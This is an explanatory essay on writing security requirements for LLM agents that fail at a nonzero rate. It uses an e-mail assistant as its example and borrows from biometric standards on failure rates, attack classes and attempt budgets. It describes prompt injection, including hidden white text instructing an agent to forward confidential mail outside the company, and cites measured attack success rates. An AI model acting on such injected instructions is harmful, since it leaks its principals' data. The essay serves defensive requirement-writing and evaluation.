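# Writing security requirements for components that fail at a nonzero rate

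## What changes when a security component sometimes fails

A security requirement states what a computer system must do, or must never do, even when someone is trying to make it do otherwise. *Security and Privacy*, a textbook chapter on software built around machine learning, sorts most such requirements into confidentiality (only authorised people can read the data), integrity (only authorised people can create or change it) and availability (nobody can take the system down or make it useless). Engineers usually write these requirements without exceptions, for example that one customer can never open another customer's files. A requirement that allowed this to happen to one customer in a thousand would seem to describe a bug.

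Language models and other machine-learned parts fit that habit badly because they break their rules in some fraction of cases. A part that behaves this way is called a stochastic component. Suppose a company installs a language-model assistant that reads incoming e-mail and can forward documents from the company's files. The company wants no confidential document to reach an outsider. If it writes "never" into the contract, it asks for a promise that no supplier of language models can honestly make. Any weaker requirement has to specify how much weaker it is, against whom it must hold, and how anyone would check it.

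### Why the classical rule has no exceptions

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that some of them were hostile and could run their own programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed putting a reference monitor between those programs and everything they might touch. The monitor checks each attempt to reach a file, a device or another program against a list of what the user behind it may do, and blocks whatever is not on the list. Anderson set three conditions: nobody can tamper with the mechanism, the system invokes it every time, and it is small enough for analysts to examine and test completely. It must be small so that analysts can establish that it "works correctly in all cases". Without that assurance, Anderson wrote, nobody has a basis for certifying the system as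 secure. GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, fell well short of this standard. It suspended its memory checks while its supervisor program was running, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse fully.

A system's trusted computing base is all the parts that must work correctly for its security to hold. Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, explained it with an office of untrusted clerks. The clerks sit in separate rooms according to their clearance, the files are kept in separate vaults according to their secrecy, and a guard patrols the hallway between them. The guard lets clerks fetch papers only from vaults at or below their own level, and deposit papers only in vaults at or above it. The guard represents the reference monitor, but can't secure the office alone. If the rooms had connecting doors, a clerk with no clearance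 could walk through and read secrets over a colleague's shoulder. The trusted computing base therefore consists of the guard, the walls and the doors together. Rushby required it to guarantee security "in all circumstances".

Suppose the guard's attention now lapses for one clerk in every hundred. The walls are as sound as before, but a clerk who wants a secret can keep walking up the hallway until the guard lets one attempt through.

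Anderson and Rushby also distrusted attack tests as evidence of security. Anderson concluded that when a "tiger team", a group of experts who try to break into a system, fails, the state of the system's security is unknown. Rushby likewise argued that penetration testing can show that flaws exist but not that none do. Whoever finds one overlooked flaw in a conventional program may be able to exploit it every time, so both men wanted the main evidence to come from analysis of the design. The US government's current catalogue of security controls, NIST SP 800-53, still includes a control for a reference monitor in nearly Anderson's words (reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*), although none of the catalogue's baselines includes it, not even the one for high-impact systems.

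### Language models, agents and prompt injection

A language model predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour comes from patterns in a very large body of text, so an analyst has no list of rules to read. Most products also choose each token partly at random, favouring the likelier ones, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that act on a user's behalf by calling tools in a loop. The e-mail assistant is an agent in this sense. It reads a message, decides to search the company's files, reads the results, and may decide to forward something.

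The developer's instructions ("summarise this message for the employee") and the message itself reach the model as one sequence of tokens, so if an outsider puts instructions in the message, the model may act on them. This is called prompt injection. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave a similar example in November 2025. An apparent enquiry from a vendor contains white text on a white background, which the user cannot see but the agent processes. The hidden text is an instruction to forward every e-mail containing the word "confidential" to an outside address.

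Security engineers have faced a similar problem in SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the user's text in a slot that the database engine never treats as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, David C warned against expecting a similar fix for prompt injection. Parameterised queries work because databases distinguish data from instructions, whereas a language model makes no such distinction and only predicts the next token. Developers can mark the untrusted text or train the model to give it less weight, but these methods only lower the odds of a successful injection, because neither creates the missing boundary between data and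 instructions.

### Three kinds of failure

A failure is the event that the requirement forbids, here, forwarding a confidential document to an outsider. A trial is one occasion on which a failure could happen, such as processing one hostile e-mail. The failure rate, p, is the probability of failure per trial. A supplier's figure of p = 1% is not very informative by itself, because its meaning depends on how the failures come about.

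Random failure is the simplest kind. Suppose the assistant receives the same hostile e-mail a thousand times and, because it chooses tokens randomly, leaks the document about ten times. The 1% failure rate then applies to that assistant with that particular e-mail. Nobody can predict which of the next thousand runs will fail.

Other failures are repeatable. A trained model only approximates the boundary its designers wanted between, say, messages to act on and messages to ignore, as *Security and Privacy* explains for classifiers. Wherever the two boundaries differ, the model is wrong every time. An assistant may resist 99 out of 100 hostile e-mails every time they arrive and give in to the other one every time. The 1% failure rate applies to that collection of e-mails and changes with the collection, even if the assistant stays the same. Real figures vary widely in this way. VentureBeat,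 citing Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), reported that injection attacks failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, while 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when the same model operated a graphical desktop without extra safeguards.

An attacker can also search for inputs that make the component fail. With access to the model's internals, an attacker can compute which small changes to an input push the output in the desired direction. With only a confidence score, the attacker can try changes and keep those that raise the score, and with less information the search is slower. The failure rate under attacks of a stated kind is called the attack success rate, and it depends on the attacker's method and effort as much as on the component. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),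 describes tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of October 2024. The strongest attack already in the test suite succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model on one set of tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest of these succeeded 81% of the time. The model was the same throughout, so neither figure is *the* failure rate of the agent, and a requirement that quotes one is incomplete unless it names the attacks used.

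### What repeated tries do to a small rate

An attacker who can send one e-mail can usually send a hundred. If each try fails to produce a leak with probability 1 − p, and the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

With a failure rate of p = 1% and k = 100 tries, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. It reaches 50% at 69 tries. When kp is well below 1, the chance is close to kp, so cutting the failure rate tenfold lets the component face about ten times as many tries at the same overall risk.

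| Failure rate per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99.997% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Independence is a strong assumption, and whether it holds depends on how the component fails. Suppose two assistants both have p = 1%. The random assistant has the same 1% chance of failing on every hostile e-mail, while the repeatable assistant always fails on one hostile e-mail in a hundred and never on the rest. An attacker who picks one hostile e-mail at random and sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of causing a leak from the random assistant and a 1% chance with the repeatable one. If the attacker instead sends 100 different e-mails, picked at random from a large supply, the chance is 63% for both. Once an e-mail has worked, however, the repeatable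 assistant is more vulnerable, because the same e-mail will work every time it is sent again, compared with 1% of the time against the random assistant. The attacker can also pass that e-mail on to others.

Measured results fall between these extremes. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time in a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. From the single-attempt rate, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. When CAISI tried five malicious tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every task had a 57% success rate per attempt, success within 25 attempts would have been almost certain. The results probably differ from the formula because some scenarios are much easier to attack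 than others. Further attempts add no new successes where the attack has already worked, and few where the model nearly always resists. When p varies between scenarios, applying the formula to the average p overstates the average chance of at least one success.

The formula can also underestimate an attacker's chance of success, because an attacker who learns something from every refused message raises p from one try to the next. The 63% figure is therefore useful for showing why a 1% failure rate is not small, but predicting what a given attacker will achieve requires measuring success over several tries directly.

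### Can a failure rate support a security claim?

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that in an agent, the model itself becomes part of the trusted computing base. They compare this with building memory protection on a hardware bit that works only with some probability. A monitor that correctly denies access 99% of the time leaves 1% for the attacker to exploit. Nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy, and attackers can use optimisation to search for inputs that make it fail to. They call provable defence on such a base a challenging and "perhaps impossible" task, though they also list it among the long-term research problems worth working on.

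Much depends on the attacker the paper assumes, who is adaptive, patient and has unlimited computing power. Given unlimited tries, any fixed p above zero eventually leads to a breach. If the attacker is limited to 100 tries and the rate is one in a million, the formula gives a risk of one in ten thousand, which many organisations would accept. Each guess at a cryptographic key also has a nonzero chance of succeeding, but there is reason to believe that no feasible search does much better than guessing. The paper's deeper objection is that nobody has yet identified a comparable security assumption for AI agents. CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% illustrates what can happen without one.

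The NCSC post addresses the same weakness and gives advice for managers. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it holds privileges that someone without them can get it to use. David C therefore considers prompt injection a residual risk, one that remains after every available measure. Organisations have to reduce its likelihood and limit its damage, chiefly through deterministic safeguards outside the model, and buyers should be wary of any product whose maker claims to stop prompt injection. If a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C writes, it may not be a good use for a language model. The company with the assistant could let it summarise mail and leave the forwarding to people. Deciding when the remaining risk is tolerable requires a number, and the post contains no method for making that decision.

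Some critics also object to accepting a nonzero failure rate. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the attack success rate against a browser agent from 23.6% to 11.2%. The software developer Simon Willison called the lower rate "still a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble seeing how releasing such agents could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. Rates have since fallen a long way. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios for a 2026 model, and 2.0% after 15 attempts in Gray Swan's more general test. These results still fall short of Willison's standard, and no finite number of tests could show that a model had met it.

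The remaining position is that a stated, tested failure rate is more useful than an absolute rule that nobody can meet. A supplier who signs "never" for a stochastic component has signed something false, and the buyer still can't tell whether this assistant is ten times better or worse than the next one. Security engineers already accept stated error rates for some components, such as fingerprint readers and other biometric checks. Testing for a rate also addresses Anderson's complaint about tiger teams. One failed break-in is little evidence about a system as a whole, but if a thousand attacks drawn from a defined set all fail, testers can put an upper limit on the failure rate for that set.

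*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the reference monitor itself. Its monitor still intercepts every tool call, but it uses the measured failure rates of the detectors and other tools involved to compute an upper limit on the probability that the call breaks the policy. It blocks the call if that limit exceeds a threshold. In one example, an agent is about to send text that depends on two earlier messages, and a classifier estimates a 45% chance that the first contains protected information and a 25% chance that the second does. A monitor that compares each probability separately with a 50% cut-off lets both messages through. But the chance that at least one is sensitive is 59% if the two are independent, and it could be as high as 70% if they are not. The new monitor uses the worst case, so its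 approximations can block a harmless call but cannot let through one whose true risk, given the input rates, is above the threshold.

Those input rates are the weak point. Solko-Breslin and colleagues allow the attacker to know the tools' failure rates but assume that the attacker cannot change them, either because the tools see only inputs from trusted sources or because they are robust to the changes an attacker could make. They treat checking that assumption as outside the scope of their paper. It holds well enough for random failures, and for repeatable ones as long as the mix of inputs stays the same. In the e-mail assistant, however, outsiders write the text that the component reads, so the company must either keep that text away from the component or measure the failure rate while somebody competent is trying to raise it.

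## The parts of a requirement that allows failures

Suppose the company's first draft of the clause reads "the assistant shall resist prompt injection". The supplier runs fifty published attacks, two of which succeed, and reports that the assistant meets the requirement. The company's own security staff then write a new attack, get the assistant to leak a document on the third try, and report that it fails. The clause doesn't specify what counts as a failure, how often failures are allowed, which attacks matter or how many tries an attacker gets, so no test could settle the disagreement.

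People who write requirements for biometric authentication have dealt with this problem for years. No two measurements of the same finger are identical, so any fingerprint reader that compares a new measurement with a stored one will accept some strangers and reject some owners. The standards therefore put error rates into the requirement itself. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), version 4.1, sets out detailed rules of this kind. It is published by the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops standards for signing in without passwords, and accredited laboratories test products against the alliance's rules. One of the alliance's programmes covers the biometric parts of phones and security keys. Another covers remote identity checks, in which software compares a person's selfie with the photograph on an identity document. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and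 colleagues, 2025), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-63B-4, sets comparable rules for US government services.

### What counts as a failure, and as a trial

A definition of failure is good enough when two people watching the same run agree on whether it failed. For the e-mail assistant, a failure is a confidential document leaving the company because of text in an incoming message. Suppose testers send the assistant 1,000 hostile e-mails. In 40 runs it writes that it will forward a file. In 25 of those it issues the command to send one, and the company's outgoing mail filter stops 20 of the messages, so five documents leave. Without a definition, a tester could report a failure rate of 4%, 2.5% or 0.5% from the same test.

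Under the definition above, the answer is 0.5%, but that figure measures the assistant and the filter together. Biometric laboratories have a similar problem because a finished phone locks after too many failed fingerprint attempts. The FIDO Alliance recommends switching that limit off while the laboratory measures the biometric part. The company can likewise switch off its mail filter during the test. Every send command then gets a document out, so the result measures the assistant alone.

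The words "because of" also need care, since an employee may have wanted the document sent. Testers can avoid arguing about causes by planting documents that no legitimate task would send outside the company, each containing an invented detail such as a fictitious account number. If the detail appears outside it, in a forwarded file, a summary or a web address, the run counts as a failure.

A trial is one hostile e-mail processed. The requirement needs to state this because the definition of a trial can decide whether a component meets its limit, as biometric standards show. Temoshok and colleagues limit the false match rate, the probability that a single comparison matches a stranger. The FIDO Alliance limits the false accept rate, which it counts per transaction. A transaction ends when the system accepts or rejects the person, and it may include several attempts. A reader that matches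 a stranger once in 10,000 comparisons and allows three attempts per transaction has a false accept rate of about 3 in 10,000, if the attempts are independent. It therefore meets a limit of 1 in 10,000 per comparison but exceeds the same limit per transaction by a factor of about three. FIDO lets the vendor choose the number of attempts, but the vendor has to declare it and keep it fixed during the test.

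The assistant may retry after an error, or open the same e-mail again a week later for a different task. One trial should therefore run from when the assistant opens the e-mail until it has finished everything it does in response, including retries. Opening the e-mail again for a new task starts a new trial.

Some runs produce no decision. When a sensor gets no usable reading from a fake finger, the FIDO Alliance counts the transaction but not an error, because not responding may be how the system defends against the attack. If every attempt by the rightful owner fails to produce a usable reading, the FIDO Alliance counts a wrongful rejection. A test of an assistant can count timeouts the same way, as no leak if the e-mail was hostile and as a refusal if the request was legitimate.

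### Which attacks, and whose

FIDO's false accept rate measures how often a reader accepts a stranger who simply presents their own finger or face. The FIDO Alliance warns that the figure "does not provide any information" about a dedicated attack, such as one with a gelatin copy of the owner's finger. A separate measure, the impostor attack presentation accept rate, gives the share of spoofing transactions that end in acceptance. FIDO limits it to 15% or 7%, depending on the certification level. At the strictest level, a certified reader may accept one ordinary stranger in 10,000 and seven fakes in 100. The second rate is 700 times the first, and a buyer who saw only the first would not know how the reader performs under attack.

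Similarly, a supplier could truthfully report that the assistant leaks a document once in every 100,000 e-mails, even if nearly all of those e-mails were harmless newsletters and meeting requests. The clause therefore has to specify that the rate is measured on hostile e-mails, and which kinds.

Averages over a mixture of attacks are nearly as misleading. Suppose the test set holds 900 e-mails with crude instructions in the body, none of which work, and 100 with instructions hidden in an attachment, of which ten work. The average failure rate is 1%, but an attacker who discovers that attachments work will send those and succeed 10% of the time. A supplier could also lower the average by adding more crude e-mails to the test set, without changing the assistant.

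FIDO's rules prevent this by setting the spoofing limit separately for each attack class. The FIDO Alliance calls such a class a "species", meaning fakes made by one production method, so gelatin fakes made from two different recipes count as two species. The laboratory tests fourteen species. For each species, it makes one fake for each of 15 people and presents each fake ten times, for a total of 150 transactions. A component meets the 15% limit for a species if it accepts at most 22 of these, and the 7% limit if it accepts at most 10. The programme for remote face checks keeps the 7% limit on each species and adds a 4% limit across all species combined.

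Temoshok and colleagues likewise require their limit of 1 in 10,000 to hold for every demographic group, and the categories to consider include sex and skin tone where they affect performance. A reader that accepted strangers at a rate of 1 in 20,000 for nine-tenths of its users and 1 in 2,000 for the remaining tenth would average slightly better than 1 in 10,000 and still fail the requirement. It may be worth applying the assistant's limit separately to each language in which the company receives mail.

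A list of attack classes also needs a description of the attacker. The FIDO Alliance sorts attacks into three levels by time, skill, equipment and how hard it is to obtain the victim's biometric features. A layperson with ordinary equipment can carry out a Level A attack, such as printing a face from social media, in less than a day. A Level B attack, such as casting a finger in silicone, takes a proficient attacker up to a week. A Level C attack takes experts with special equipment more than a week. Certification tests cover six classes from Level A and eight from Level B, four of which the laboratory must tailor to the technology in the product. The tests include no Level C attacks, so the certificate gives no figure for them, for example for an expert using a theatrical mask.

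FIDO assumes at every level that the attacker can study the product beforehand, because anyone can buy one. The same assumption is sensible for the assistant, because an outsider can open an account with the same supplier, rehearse attacks in private and send the company only the ones that worked. The outsider probably doesn't know the company's own settings and file names. If the clause doesn't specify what the attacker knows, the supplier can test with e-mails written by someone who has never seen the product. CAISI's results with attacks developed for one model suggest that such a test could miss many attacks that would work. The list of classes will become outdated as people invent new attacks, so the clause should also state who may add to it.

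### The threshold and the confidence level

The threshold, p*, is the highest failure rate that the requirement allows. NIST tightened the false match rate in its biometric guidance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*, the change reflects improvements in the technology and a wish to align with other standards, including FIDO's. Setting a threshold this way is reasonable for a mature product with many competing suppliers, but a company buying an e-mail assistant has better reason to start from the losses it can bear and work back to p*.

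The FIDO Alliance certifies biometric components at four levels, but its document contradicts itself about which levels have the stricter limit on the false accept rate. The table of certification criteria sets the limit at 1% for Levels 1 and 2 and 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, for Levels 1+ and 2+. The text on the false accept rate sets it at 1 in 100 for Levels 1 and 1+ and 1 in 10,000 for Levels 2 and 2+. The revision history for version 4.1 records a fix for inconsistencies in the levels.

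The table is almost certainly right. Levels 1 and 2 require only 25 test subjects, who can be paired in 300 ways, and by FIDO's calculation 300 comparisons without an error show only that the rate is below about 0.54%. A test of that size is too small to establish a rate of 1 in 10,000. The section on test size also agrees with the table that Levels 1+ and 2+ require 245 subjects and have a limit of 0.01%. A purchaser who wrote "FIDO Level 2" into a contract could still find themselves arguing over a hundredfold difference, which is a good reason to write the number into the clause instead of a level's name.

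A threshold applies to the true failure rate, which a test can only estimate. If testers send ten hostile e-mails and see no leak, the assistant could still be one that leaks one time in ten, since such an assistant would produce that result 35% of the time. The confidence level limits the chance that a component with a failure rate above the threshold will pass. At 95% confidence, that chance is at most 5%. FIDO's strict limit applies to the upper bound of a one-sided 80% confidence interval, so a reader slightly worse than 1 in 10,000 has up to about one chance in five of passing. In a simulation that the FIDO Alliance describes, with 298,900 comparisons, a reader at exactly 1 in 10,000 would make about 30 errors on average but would need 23 or fewer to pass. At 95% confidence, it would need 17 or fewer.

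The spoofing limits have no such margin. Ten acceptances in 150 is an observed rate of 6.7%, which passes the 7% limit even though the true rate could easily be higher. A reader of the certificate sees two percentages and can't tell that only one of them includes an allowance for chance.

Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating product security, has a model sentence that combines these parts. It appears in the Biometrics iTC's *collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2026), a January draft of version 2.1 from the technical community that maintains the scheme's biometric requirements. (The autumn conference programme, in ICCC's *Biometric Security iTC Status Update (C23a)* (2026), lists the publication of version 2.1 among the group's updates.) The person specifying a product fills in four blanks: a false match or false accept rate of at most 0.01%,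 a false non-match or false reject rate of at most 5%, and a confidence level of at least 80% for each. The sentence covers only the "casual" attacker, who uses their own finger or face. The Biometrics iTC lists the "scripted" attacker, who follows public instructions for making a fake, as a separate threat, and other requirements deal with spoofing.

### How many tries the attacker gets

All the rates so far are for a single try. FIDO's rules for remote face checks make the system stop after five transactions. If a fake succeeds 7% of the time, the formula for independent tries gives the chance of at least one success as

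1 − (1 − 0.07)^5 ≈ 30%

So a system could meet the 7% limit and the five-try limit and still admit nearly a third of the attackers who use that kind of fake. At a spoof rate of 15%, it would admit 56% of them.

The 150 transactions in a class may well not be independent, because they come from only 15 fakes. Ten acceptances could come from many different fakes, or all from one fake that works every time. In the second case the 30% falls back to about 7%, but one person in fifteen has no protection. Testers can distinguish the two cases only if they report results for each fake, which a clause can require.

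The number of tries that a requirement assumes is its attempt budget, k. For sign-in devices, the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Authenticator Security Requirements* (2025) tie k to the error rate in a single formula. At the lowest level, the probability P that a brute-force attack succeeds within t days must satisfy

P(t) ≤ max(0.017, (24t + 16) / 10,000)

For a biometric device, P is the false accept rate multiplied by the number of tries the device allows. This product must stay within 1.7% for the first 6.4 days, after which the limit rises. In that time, a device with a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000 may allow 170 tries, and one with a rate of 1 in 50,000 may allow 850. At the next levels the limit rises half as fast, so it stays at 1.7% for 12.8 days. The FIDO Alliance calls these limits "way too lax" and says it set them to accommodate the PIN settings of certain phones. It recommends either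 a delay of at least 30 seconds after three failures, increasing with each further failure, or a switch to another method after the sixteenth failure.

The formula lets a supplier make up for a weaker component by allowing fewer tries. But it applies only to the attack that the document defines, in which someone brings an unlimited number of "friends" who each try their own finger. If the same 1.7% limit covered fakes that succeed 7% of the time, a single try would exceed it.

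Extra chances can also hide inside what looks like one try. When an owner enrols several fingers, a stranger's finger has several stored prints to match. The FIDO Alliance computes the combined false accept rate as

1 − (1 − FAR)^B

where FAR is the rate for one finger and B is the number of fingers enrolled, and it requires the result to stay at or below 1 in 10,000. A reader with a rate of 1 in 25,000 can have two fingers, which gives about 1 in 12,500, but not three, which gives about 1 in 8,300. The e-mail equivalent is a message to a mailing list. If twenty employees receive it and the assistant processes all twenty copies, the attacker has sent one e-mail and had twenty trials.

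Temoshok and colleagues allow five consecutive failures, or ten if the system can detect spoofs to the recommended standard. After that, the system must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further try. After 50 failures in total, or 100 with spoof detection, it must switch the biometric off. A stranger with a 1 in 10,000 chance per try has about a 1% chance of succeeding within 100 tries, but a fake that succeeds 7% of the time has a 52% chance within ten independent tries. To compensate, the rules allow biometrics only alongside a physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key, that the attacker would also have to obtain. Temoshok and colleagues' reasons include that the false match rate ignores active impersonation and that biometric comparison is probabilistic while the other factors are deterministic.

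| | FIDO Alliance, sign-in components | FIDO Alliance, remote face checks | Temoshok and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger accepted, no spoof | 1% or 0.01%, by level | 1% or 0.033%, by level | 0.01% in every demographic group, per comparison |
| Spoof accepted | 15% or 7% per attack class, by level | 7% per attack class and 4% overall | under 7% (recommended) |
| Owner refused | 7% or 5%, by level | 7% or 5%, by level and source of the photograph | under 5% (recommended) |
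| Limit on tries | false accept rate × tries at most 1.7% in the first 6.4 or 12.8 days | 5 transactions | 5 or 10 before delays, 50 or 100 in total |

A budget also needs a scope that defines which attempts count and whether the attacker must impersonate a specific person. NIST's limits count consecutive failures, and the guidelines recommend resetting the count after a successful sign-in. A flatmate who tries four times every evening would never reach a limit of five, as long as the owner signs in each morning. Lafourcade and Thiry-Atighehchi (2024) calculated how many trials an attacker needs in an "untargeted" attack, where impersonating anyone in a database is enough. If a stranger's finger has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of matching each of 1,000 enrolled people, it matches at least one of them 9.5% of the time.

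For the assistant, k should count all the hostile e-mails that one attacker sends across the company's mailboxes, because an attacker who wants any confidential document has no reason to send them all to the same person. A phone with biometric unlocking counts failed tries and locks itself, but an inbox keeps accepting mail, and an attacker can always use a new address. Unless the company builds something that limits the tries, k is only an assumption about attackers, and the clause should present it as one.

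### Wrongly refused legitimate use

A requirement that limits failures also needs a limit on how often the component refuses legitimate requests. Without one, an assistant that never forwarded anything would meet every limit discussed so far, but it would be useless to an employee who has to get a contract to the company's lawyers by noon.

Biometric systems show this trade-off. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and accepts anything above a cut-off. Raising the cut-off keeps out more strangers but also turns away more owners. Each cut-off is an operating point with its own pair of error rates. Suppose a filter in the e-mail assistant scores each message for suspicion. At a lenient setting, it misses 5% of hostile e-mails and blocks 1% of legitimate ones. At a strict setting, it misses 1% and blocks 8%. A supplier could advertise "1% missed, 1% blocked" because each number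 is true at some setting, even though no setting achieves both.

FIDO's rules let the vendor choose the operating point, but it must stay fixed during testing, and the laboratory must use the same one for false accepts, false rejects and spoofing. Temoshok and colleagues also require a fixed threshold and add that changing it for each demographic group is not feasible. An assistant rarely has a single threshold, but the developer's instructions, any extra classifiers and the rules about when to ask an employee for confirmation together have the same effect. The company should keep all of these the same when it measures leaks and refusals.

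The companion limit should be stricter when refusals do more harm. Temoshok and colleagues note that designers usually favour a low false match rate, because a rejected owner can often try again or sign in some other way. Similarly, an employee whose request the e-mail assistant refuses can forward the file by hand in a minute, but nobody can recall a leaked document. With 500 legitimate forwarding requests a day, a 5% limit allows 25 refusals, which is tolerable. A 30% limit would allow 150, and employees would press for looser settings, under which the measured leak rate would no longer apply.

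The legitimate requests in the test have to be realistic, or the refusal rate will look better than it is. The FIDO Alliance has each test subject verify ten times under varying conditions, such as different lighting for faces or different finger pressure. For the assistant, the difficult cases are harmless messages that resemble attacks, which a test set of newsletters would not contain. Examples are a customer writing "please forward this to your accounts department" and an employee ordering the assistant to send a confidential file to an outside auditor.

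An average can hide a high refusal rate in one group, just as it can hide problems with attacks. The FIDO Alliance offers an optional evaluation that requires a false reject rate below 6% in each age, gender and skin-tone group analysed. The company's legal department sends confidential documents to outsiders all day and may well get most of the refusals, so it could need its own limit.

### The version and settings that were tested

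A measured failure rate applies only to the configuration tested, as the contrasting results for Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment and on a graphical desktop showed. If the clause does not specify the configuration, the supplier can test one with few permissions and deliver another that can search every folder. Suppliers also sometimes replace hosted models, and the buyer may not notice.

The FIDO Alliance's certification policy (2024) addresses both problems. Each certificate states the product version, the test environment, the level achieved with its spoofing limit, and the version of the requirements that applied. The vendor also lists in advance the changes that other manufacturers may make when they build the part into their devices, and the laboratory checks that performance stays intact. These changes need no new certification. Other changes do, and how much work is required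 depends on what they affect. For a minor software change that does not affect matching, the vendor writes a justification. After a major software change that does affect matching, the laboratory retests with the data it collected the first time, as long as the vendor has never received those data. If the sensor changes along with the software, certification starts again.

The condition about the data would suit language models well, because a supplier who has seen the test e-mails can train the next version to resist exactly those e-mails. A retest would then be weak evidence of how the new version handles other e-mails. For the assistant, the configuration includes the model and its version, the developer's instructions, the tools and folders it can use, any filters, and the setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words. A new model counts as a major change even if the supplier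 describes it as an improvement.

### A complete clause for the e-mail assistant

Every figure in the clause below except p* is an example that the company would adapt to its own mail and staff. The company chooses p* based on how much harm a leak would do and on the attempt budget in item 4.

> 1. A failure occurs when text in an incoming message causes a confidential document, or any information from it, to leave the company by any route. In tests, the company plants documents that no legitimate task sends outside, and counts a failure whenever any of their contents leave.
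>
> 2. A trial is the assistant's processing of one hostile e-mail in one mailbox, from opening it to finishing all resulting actions, including retries. A run that ends in an error or without a response is a trial without a failure, unless information has already left. Opening the e-mail again for a new task is a new trial.
>
> 3. The requirement applies separately to each attack class in Annex A, which includes at least visible instructions in the message, hidden text, instructions in attachments, and messages that imitate a colleague. The company may add classes, and the supplier then has 30 days to show that the assistant meets the requirement for them.
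>
> 4. The attacker is skilled, has read the public documentation and can rehearse without limit on their own copy of the product, but has not seen the company's files or settings. The attacker's budget is assumed to be k = 100 trials in 30 days, counted across all of the company's mailboxes. The assistant does not enforce this limit.
>
> 5. In each attack class, the probability of failure per trial shall not exceed p*. The supplier shall demonstrate this at a confidence level of 95%, with the company's outgoing mail filter switched off.
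>
> 6. With the same settings, the assistant shall wrongly refuse or fail to complete no more than 5% of the legitimate requests described in Annex B, also at a confidence level of 95%. Annex B includes authorised transfers of confidential documents to outsiders and harmless messages that contain instructions.
>
> 7. Items 5 and 6 apply to the configuration in Annex C, which records the model version, developer's instructions, tools, permissions, filters and all other settings. The supplier shall not change this configuration without the company's written consent. After any change that Annex C does not list as permitted, acceptance lapses until the assistant passes a new test with e-mails that the supplier has not seen.

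## What AI security standards and laws ask for today

The clause for the e-mail assistant leaves p* blank. Someone buying a fingerprint reader can copy a figure from the FIDO Alliance or NIST, but as of December 2026 the main standards and laws on AI security don't provide one for the assistant. They require suppliers to assess threats, take suitable measures and run tests, but let the supplier or the customer decide how often an attack may succeed.

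### ETSI's baseline standard

ETSI, a European standards organisation for telecommunications and computing, published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) in April of that year as a technical specification, TS 104 223. Its successor, published in December 2025, is a full European Standard, EN 304 223. According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), the upgrade involved consulting the national standards bodies of over 30 European countries, and the UK's NCSC was among the contributors.

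The new standard from ETSI (2025) requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". Read literally, this requirement allows no exceptions. Other provisions accept some risk. Operators must apply controls in line with "their corporate risk tolerance", and ETSI wants everyone involved to recognise that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even with controls in place.

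If the assistant leaks a document in two of fifty attacks, one assessor could conclude that it doesn't withstand attacks, while another could conclude that it does, because the company has examined and accepted the remaining risk. The wording supports both conclusions, so it has the same defect as the company's first draft, "the assistant shall resist prompt injection".

The testing provisions require developers to test whatever they release "as part of a security assessment process" and operators to test again before deployment. ETSI recommends independent testers but does not require them. The 2025 specification contains no failure rate, test procedure or confidence level, and the European Standard keeps the specification's wording on design and testing. An assistant that failed in 40% of attacks could therefore satisfy the testing provisions, as long as the developer and operator had run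 the tests.

The standard still covers much of what the company needs besides the number. Developers must tell operators about threats they cannot resolve. Anyone who intends to use a released model must re-run evaluations on it. The 2025 specification also requires operators to log system and user actions, and the company will need those logs if it suspects a leak. The specification recommends treating a major update as a new version and testing it again, which item 7 of the company's clause makes compulsory.

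A conformance test could give "withstand" a definite meaning. A September 2025 ETSI draft refers readers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating systems against the standard. In January 2026, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described that document as still in development. When ETSI (2026) released the standard, it also announced TR 104 159, a report on generative AI that is to be more prescriptive where necessary. However, ETSI technical reports cannot impose requirements.

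### The AI Act and its unfinished standard

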